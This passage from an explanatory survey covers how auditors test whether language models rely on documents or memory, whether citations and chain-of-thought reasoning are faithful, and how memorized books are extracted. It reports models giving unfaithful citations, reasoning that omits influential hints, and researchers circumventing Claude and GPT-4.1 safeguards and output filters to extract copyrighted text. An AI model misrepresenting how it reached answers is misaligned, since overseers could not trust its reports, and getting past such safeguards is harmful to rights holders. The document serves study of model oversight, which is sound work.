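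For the obscure subjects, the study compared two prompts. In one, the model had already given its own answer, and the user then mentioned a source that disagreed. In the other, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were:

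| Pairs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had to decide whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician. In both of its answers, it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then accepted in one answer that there might be a politician with the same name, and rejected that possibility in the other. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly differed more when its decision changed than when it stayed the same.

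The similarity scores may understate how informative the reasoning is. The removed phrases credit a source, so a reader would expect to find differences there. A measure of overall similarity can also miss a single word that reverses the meaning. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the facts a model recites about a subject reveal little about whether it will follow the document. Testing whether written reasoning is faithful in general requires changing the reasoning itself.

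Confidence ratings were slightly more useful. For obscure subjects, models tended to give higher ratings when they had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Models were also more likely to follow the document when their confidence was lower. Claude, however, often followed the document with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata recommends that monitors track confidence instead of arguments, but this correlation is too weak to establish the source of any single answer.

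Models also sometimes presented information they had just read as their own knowledge. A text search flagged this in up to 15% of Llama 4 Maverick's answers that followed the false document, and in 4–6% of such answers from the other models, though about 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms. In one case, Llama supported a false answer by inventing a village called The Hague in Nebraska.

### Correct citations that are not faithful

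A model can cite a document for a statement that it produced from knowledge in its weights. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it.

Suppose a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that says this. The citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The resulting citation looks identical to a faithful one. A model that matches words in this way might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, and that citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

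To test for this, they took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, added them to other documents, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. They did not run a control without the added statements, so some of these citations might have occurred anyway.

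In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added the control and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

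For relevant documents that the model had not cited before, the citation moved to the altered document at these rates:

| Dataset | Citations that moved |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% |

The control rate for these uncited documents was zero, because removing the added words restored the original prompt. The control made a large difference for documents that the answer already cited for another sentence. All the answers had cited those documents before the change, so it isn't alarming that between 79% and 90% still did afterwards. For uncited documents, the control can't explain why the rates are so far below the earlier 57%. The two studies used different models and prompts and counted cases differently.

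Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' rates were similar to the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so this kind of training does not appear to improve citations much, if at all.

These rates measure how easily a few words can redirect a citation, not how often a model answers from memory. The model may have taken its answer from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation badly. A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, since the model could have answered from memory and then cited the document that matched best. The added words also give the altered document some connection to the claim, so citing it is not completely baseless.

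An auditor can test a citation more directly by changing the relevant fact in the cited document and checking whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, another passage or the model's memory may have been enough to produce the answer.

### What visible documents offer an auditor

People can read, check and correct knowledge in documents without changing the model's weights. An operator who finds an error can change one sentence and see whether the answer changes, without finding where the model stores the fact. Knowing which passages influenced an answer also helps with checking it. Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers more accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave it only the passages that ContextCite had picked out, instead of the full context.

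An auditor can most easily tell where an answer came from when the model could not have learned it in training. If the question is about a company's internal records or yesterday's news, the auditor can first ask it without the documents. If the model repeatedly fails without them and succeeds with them, the documents supplied something it needed. Replacing a name or number in the documents with an invented one makes the test stricter, because the model can't have memorized the new value and is very unlikely to guess it.

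When a document correctly states a well-known fact, these tests still can't settle whether the model used the document or its memory. Many answers also combine the two. If a document states only that the Kharga Oasis lies in Egypt, the model has to recall that Cairo is Egypt's capital. Removing the document might well change the answer, and the model might cite it, but the document would support only the oasis's location.

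## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model can write that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt and that the capital of Egypt is Cairo, even if it reached its answer another way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Reading the reasoning can't establish this, so researchers change either the text or the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. The two methods can give different results for the same piece of reasoning.

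### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual from parametric faithfulness. Written reasoning is contextually faithful if changing the text changes the answer. It is parametrically faithful if it states knowledge in the model's weights and removing that knowledge changes the answer.

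Suppose that two models write the same steps about the Kharga Oasis and both answer "Cairo". In one test, the auditor changes "Egypt" to "Sudan" in the written steps and lets each model finish. In another, the auditor removes the fact that the oasis lies in Egypt from each model's weights and asks for an immediate answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Route to an immediate answer | Kharga → Egypt → Cairo | Kharga → Cairo |
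| Answer after the text changes to "Sudan" | Cairo | Khartoum |
| Answer after the fact about Egypt is gone from the weights | no longer Cairo | Cairo |
| Contextual faithfulness | fails | passes |
| Parametric faithfulness | passes | fails |

Model A uses its knowledge of Egypt, and the altered text doesn't change its answer. Model B's answer follows whatever text it has, but the model never uses Egypt as an intermediate step when it reaches "Cairo" on its own.

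Tutek and colleagues consider parametric faithfulness the stronger property, because a model can recover from its weights whatever an auditor removes from the text. That is why Model A fails the contextual test. But their test uses immediate answers, so it doesn't show how a model uses its reasoning after writing it. An auditor who wants to know whether correcting a step would correct the answer still needs the contextual test.

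### Answers available before the reasoning

Written reasoning is post-hoc if the model already has its answer when it starts writing. Cox and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning in five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered two-option questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

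The researchers ran three tests on every model and task. They trained a probe on the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything, to predict its final answer. They also took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. Finally, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average:

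| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social actions | −0.2 | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes worked least well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, so the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where deleting it changed 52% of answers for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

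The results for anachronisms show why a single contextual test is not enough. Deleting the reasoning had little effect, which suggests that the models didn't need it, but wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can therefore have an answer before it writes any reasoning and still change that answer because of the reasoning.

Deleting a model's written reasoning can show that the model is able to answer without it, but not that the model ignored it when it was there. The probes also need caution, because the wording alone can reveal the answer, as when a sentence about the battle of Iwo Jima mentions an iPhone.

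Cox and colleagues also studied what the models wrote when steering along the probes' directions flipped a correct answer to a wrong one. Sometimes a model invented a premise. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify calling a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible. In other cases the premises were right but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

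The researchers take the second pattern as evidence that the answer can bypass the written steps. But they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model acting as judge found 47 with false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 with both faults. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect was general damage to the responses.

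GPT-OSS 20B was the only model in the study trained specifically to reason. Probes predicted its answers much less well than the other models' answers on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on it. The evidence that models settle on an answer before writing their reasoning therefore comes mainly from small models without such training.

### Following the influence of the text through the model

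Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, left the written reasoning as it was and patched the activations instead. They ran a model with and without reasoning. At one layer, they copied activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. They then did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. If the two drops at layer $\ell$ are $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$, their mediation index is

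$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

They set the index to zero when both drops are tiny and keep very small denominators from inflating it. Drops of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, most models had a positive index in only a few layers. The index averaged 0.082 across layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large but did not have the same reasoning training. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.0014, and Qwen3-4B had an index of zero at every layer. On school math problems, the index tended to be higher when the problem required more computation.

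A low index does not prove that a model bypassed its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may already have carried the content of the steps to other positions, where patching the reasoning tokens can't remove it. The control can also lower the index. If patching words in the question causes as large a drop as patching the reasoning, the two cancel out and the index is zero, even if the reasoning mattered a great deal.

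Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as a route. Information about the answer $A$ should pass from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$, with no shortcut from $P$ to $A$. This requires three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
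- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The steps about the Kharga Oasis are sufficient, since anyone who reads them can predict "Cairo". They would be incomplete if they left out a hint in the prompt that affected the answer. They would be unnecessary if the model answered "Cairo" whatever the steps were.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving only the reasoning to a second model and checking how certain it is of the answer. For necessity, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token $t$, written $g_t$, and take the share that falls on the reasoning:

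$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

The same share calculated for the prompt tokens indicates a shortcut. A validation test compared two models on science questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures based on certainty and sensitivity ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected. Another measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the reasoning and records how much the prediction shifts, incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

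With only two models to rank, a useless measure would produce the right order half the time. The measures may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. Jia and colleagues also changed the training to discourage shortcuts from prompt to answer, which made the models' use of shortcuts more visible in their reasoning.

### Erasing a written step from the weights

Tutek and colleagues test parametric faithfulness as follows:

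1. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning, and keep it only if the model gives the same answer both times.
2. They split the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, they start from the original model and use negative preference optimization, one of the unlearning methods described earlier, to make the sentence's content words less likely. They change only the second matrix in each feed-forward layer.
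4. They ask the altered model for an immediate answer, with no reasoning in the prompt.

Let $y$ be the original answer, $M$ the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ the model after unlearning step $r_i$, with the new answer $y^{(i)*}$. The researchers calculate two scores:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, r_i : y \neq y^{(i)*}\big], \qquad \mathrm{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

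The hard score counts the whole chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. The soft score measures how much unlearning a single step lowers the answer's probability. If unlearning "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" lowers the probability of "Cairo" from 0.9 to 0.3, that step scores 0.6.

They tested four models with 3–8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For comparison, they ran a contextual test in which another model inserts a mistake into one written step. The table gives the share of chains that each test counted as faithful, as a range across the four sets:

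| Model | Unlearning a step | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29–44% | 16–32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64–71% | 31–65% |
| Mistral-7B | 40–60% | 30–37% |
| Phi-3-mini | 22–54% | 28–52% |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It lowered scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, by at most 0.3 points.

Some of these changes are probably side effects. Unlearning one step left 94.8–99.5% of answers to other questions from the same set unchanged, but a chain has about five steps and counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of science questions, 96.1% of the other answers were unchanged. If the steps had independent effects, side effects alone would make about $1 - 0.961^5 = 18\%$ of chains look faithful. The measured 69% is well above this, but some of the lower results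 in the table are closer to what side effects alone would produce.

Tutek and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly they unlearned the steps, the more often answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, so the correlation does not settle whether the reasoning is faithful.

If unlearning changes no answer, the chain may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have missed the knowledge, or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. The knowledge may also remain available in other question formats, as Elhelo and colleagues found. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound.

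The requirement that both answers agree is a larger limitation for an auditor, because it excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer. Those are the questions where the written steps most likely influenced the answer.

The steps that mattered in this test often differed from the ones people would pick. The researchers asked people to rate how well each of 100 sampled steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had only a 0.15 correlation with the soft score, or 0.27 after excluding steps whose unlearning made the original answer more likely.

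Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also found that the features affecting a model's answer did not always correspond to anything in its written reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active at the answer position both when the model answered immediately and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared features from the immediate run lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect.

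They interpret a large drop as evidence of faithfulness. But both runs are about to produce the same answer at that position, so some of the shared features may just promote that answer. Removing them would lower the answer's probability even if the written steps played no part in reaching it.

### What happens when training rewards faithfulness

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model for one kind of faithfulness affects the other, which would suggest that the two are related. They used three models with 4–8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one measure of faithfulness, and trained the model toward the highest-scoring chain. In half of the setups, they also trained it away from the lowest-scoring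 one. They then scored the trained model on all the measures.

Training for parametric faithfulness improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), and training for contextual faithfulness improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 (83%). But the size of the improvement was less predictable when training used a contextual measure. Depending on the measure and the question set, the parametric score rose by between about a fifth and four-fifths as much as it did when trained for directly. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend parametric faithfulness as the training target. All the gains were small, and even direct training raised the parametric score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

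The contextual measures did not always improve together. In 8 of 12 cases, training models to be sensitive to mistakes inserted in their reasoning made their answers less stable when the reasoning was paraphrased. A model should change its answer when a step becomes false but not when only the wording changes, and training for sensitivity can apparently make it react to both. An auditor who reads that a model's reasoning has become more faithful therefore needs to know which measure improved.

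### The dispute over unmentioned hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the conclusion. The researchers were responding to the common practice of treating written reasoning as a way to interpret the model, which they estimate occurred in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems.

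Their main evidence comes from experiments with hints. In one they describe, the example questions in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

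In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that these experiments test only whether the written reasoning is complete. A model's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still include other steps that mattered to the answer.

They first reproduced the earlier result. When a hint changed the answer, three small models failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to the same chains. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. At least half of the testable chains from Llama-3.2-3B counted as faithful under the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues.

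They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with a hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes in each case, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

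Suppose the prompt mentions a professor who thinks the answer to the Kharga question is Khartoum, and the model writes that the oasis lies in Sudan. The researcher removes the professor from the prompt but keeps this reasoning. If the probability of "Khartoum" is now 40% instead of 2%, the indirect effect is 38 percentage points. When the three small models received a hint of this kind, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, reasoning written after a hint hidden in formatting code made the hinted answer less likely.

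This is good evidence that reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning the hint, but it doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation. In the Kharga example, the sentence about Sudan does lead to "Khartoum", but a reader would conclude that the model was mistaken about geography and would never learn about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% at $k = 16$. They take the rise as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts in any random process. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the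 time. The flat curves for less conspicuous hints are also consistent with models almost never mentioning them. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish the two explanations for any single question.

Their judge for detecting mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

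The two sides disagree less about the results than about what faithfulness requires. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that it is useful for communication. Completeness matters to an auditor who wants to know where an answer came from, because an unmentioned influence may have decided the answer. Sampling several chains of reasoning is still worthwhile, since one may reveal an influence that the others omit. Explanations that models give afterwards can also differ from how they reached the answer, as in the earlier case of a model that described adding two numbers by a method it had not used.

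### Steps that look important

Even if every written step had some effect, a reader would want to know which ones mattered most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this by resampling. They cut the reasoning off after a given step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of step $a$ after the text $s$ is the change it makes:

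$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance, measured before the step, that the model will reach the original answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same chance measured after the step. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look equally important to a reader. The first time, the chance did not change. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

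Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the important steps from the text alone, using math solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. Only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers scored these judges by average precision, where random guessing gets about 0.02. A perfect judge would reach only 0.5–0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that.

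Judges trained on the task reached 0.28–0.30 for solutions with a wrong final answer but only 0.065–0.10 for correct ones. The difference may be partly an artifact, because the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognize. In a correct solution, the judge would have to recognize the moment when the model worked out how to solve the problem.

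A step can have an importance of zero and still be necessary. If a model always writes that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt and then always answers "Cairo", its chance of reaching that answer is 100% from the start. Writing "Egypt" doesn't raise that chance, even if the model relies on the word. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish their measure from logical necessity.

The share of responses likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 25% for Qwen3-1.7B to 39% for Qwen3-8B. Switching on the smaller model's reasoning mode raised it from 24% to 61% on a narrower set of problems. Du and colleagues conclude that in such cases the model had effectively solved the problem before it began responding. But here too, every resampled continuation included further reasoning, so the models may instead have become more reliable at working the problems out in writing.

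The method is more convincing for comparing prompts. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of responses contained at least one important step. With a hint added, the figure fell to 15%, and the chance of reaching the final answer was often close to 100% from the start. This indicates that the hint had largely determined the answer, even if the text that followed looked like deliberation.

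### Reasoning without written steps

Models can also work through several steps without writing any of them down, as in the earlier Dallas experiment, and newer models can solve harder problems this way.

An auditor deciding how much weight to give a model's written steps should first ask for an immediate answer. If the model reliably answers "Cairo" without the steps, they may have had no influence, but if it succeeds only with them, they probably contributed something. In the studies above, probes were less able to predict answers on logical deduction, patching the reasoning had more effect on longer calculations, and the hardest math problems almost always had at least one important step.

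A model that succeeds only with written steps may still not be using their content, because extra tokens alone can help, as the filler numbers did in Greenblatt's experiment. To check, the auditor can replace the steps with filler of the same length. If the model fails with the filler, and its answer changes to match when the steps are altered, that is good evidence that it used the content of the steps.

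Some researchers deliberately build models that do part of their reasoning in activations. At each step, a method called Soft Thinking passes on a blend of token vectors weighted by their probabilities, such as 90% "Egypt" and 10% "Sudan", instead of choosing one token. Another method, called Coconut, feeds the model's last activation vector back in as the next input. Supporters expect such vectors to replace written steps, take up less space and keep several possibilities open at once.

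Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, turned these expectations into four requirements. Replacing the text with the vector should leave the model's predictions unchanged. The vector should contain only what the output needs. Different answers should have different vectors. And the vector should stay the same when only the wording changes, while preserving any uncertainty about the answer. For the first requirement, they measure how much of the written reasoning a vector $T$ recovers:

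$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(T)$ measures how much the model's predictions with the vector differ from its predictions with the original text. $\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)$ measures how much its predictions with neither differ from its predictions with the text. If the vector reduces the difference from 2 to 0.5, it has recovered 75% of what the text contributed.

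Three methods that need no further training failed all four requirements on five open models, and their vectors did not encode the reasoning they were supposed to replace. Three methods that involve training, tested on school math problems, were generally better at replacing the text. A model may answer correctly without using the vectors, so accuracy can hide these failures.

Seddik and Fard deliberately leave readability out of their four requirements, so a vector could meet them all and still be meaningless to a person. An auditor of a model that reasons in such vectors would have no written steps to edit or delete, and would need access to the activations to investigate its reasoning.

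## Verifying that an output was copied from training data

An auditor may want to know whether a passage in a model's output was copied from a particular text, such as a novel or newspaper article. This is easier to test than most questions about factual knowledge, because the auditor can compare the two texts word for word. The auditor still has to rule out that the model produced the same words by chance or took them from the prompt.

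### Memorization, extraction and market substitution

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates three things that people often confuse. Memorization means that a model's weights store a piece of training data in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces memorized text in its outputs. Market substitution is the copyright law question of whether a copy is close and complete enough that someone could use it instead of buying the original.

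Extraction is evidence of memorization, since a model can't reproduce a long text from its weights unless the weights store it. A failed attempt at extraction is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text, because there may be a way to elicit it that nobody has found. A model can also reproduce memorized text without replacing the original in the market, as when it outputs one page of a 300-page novel.

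### Why the length of a match matters

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call an output extracted. The reason is that the probability of a chance match falls with every additional token. Suppose a model has never seen a certain passage, but because it is good at English, it gives each next token a probability of 30%. The chance that it writes a particular run of five tokens is then

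$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or about 1 in 400. In 100 attempts, it would write those five tokens at least once about 22% of the time. For a run of 50 tokens, the chance is

$$0.3^{50} \approx 7 \times 10^{-27}$$

and no realistic number of attempts would produce a match. A model that writes 50 such tokens exactly has almost certainly memorized them.

The strength of a match as evidence of copying depends on how improbable the text is, and length is only a convenient proxy for that. The numbers from 1 to 100 take up more than 50 tokens, but a model can write them without having memorized any particular document. A long match is also not evidence if the auditor put the text in the prompt. A model that reproduces a Bible verse quoted in a novel has memorized the verse, but it may not have been trained on the novel.

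### The probability of a passage

The simplest test for extraction gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the rest. The result is a yes or a no. But models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next. A more informative measure is the probability $p$ that the model continues with exactly the right text. This is the product of the probabilities of the tokens $x_t$, each given everything before it:

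$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

An auditor who can see output probabilities can calculate $p$ without generating any text. The auditor runs the model once on the whole passage and multiplies the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually follow.

An auditor who can see only text has to sample. If the samples are independent, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in $n$ attempts is

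$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Take a 50-token passage with $p = 0.01$. The model gives each token a probability of about $0.01^{1/50} \approx 0.91$ on average (the geometric mean), which is very high for ordinary prose. To have a 95% chance of seeing the passage, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

samples. If the passage doesn't appear in that many samples, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 1% for this prompt. The model might still have memorized the passage, and another prompt might elicit it more easily.

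### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to find how much of specific books a model has memorized. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over random samples of training data, but a court needs to know about a specific book, and an average can hide how much of that book was memorized. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the sequences sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

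The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of 10 characters. At every step, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these windows. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to about 87% per token. They measured coverage as the share of the book's characters in at least one extracted passage.

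They tested 200 books on 14 models. The table compares two of the books at stricter thresholds. One is the first *Harry Potter* novel, and the other is *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its Llama models:

| Model | Book | Coverage at $p \ge 1\%$ | Coverage at $p \ge 10\%$ | Coverage at $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
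| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both books, so training on a book was not enough to make a model memorize it. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were often popular titles, which people quote and copy widely online. Memorization also differed between models of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

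Coverage also depends on how much of the book the prompt includes. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. Low coverage may therefore only mean that the prompts were too short.

Cooper and colleagues checked the method for false positives with two negative controls, which are tests on text the model can't have memorized. The first used copyrighted books and Phi 4, a model that was not trained on whole books of this kind. In *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the method flagged only four short regions, which contained famous quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. The second used Llama models and four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these books, the highest probability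 was below $10^{-13}$ percent. The controls are good evidence that the method rarely mistakes ordinary fluency for memorization, but the large gap between these probabilities and the threshold suggests that the threshold misses some memorized text.

High coverage doesn't mean that a whole book can be extracted in one piece, because each window in this test starts with 50 tokens of the real book. The researchers also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They supplied only the first few words, then let the model continue from its own output, with a small correction at chapter endings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, not representative of most of the books they tested.

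### Books in production models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they don't report the probability of a given passage and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the unmodified first request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards. For all four models, the researchers also adjusted the later requests to avoid output filters.

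The researchers didn't know what was in these models' training data, so they set a stricter standard than 50 tokens. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. The best runs for *Harry Potter* gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
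| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0%, which is still about 3,200 words of the book, reflects the refusal at least as much as the contents of its weights.

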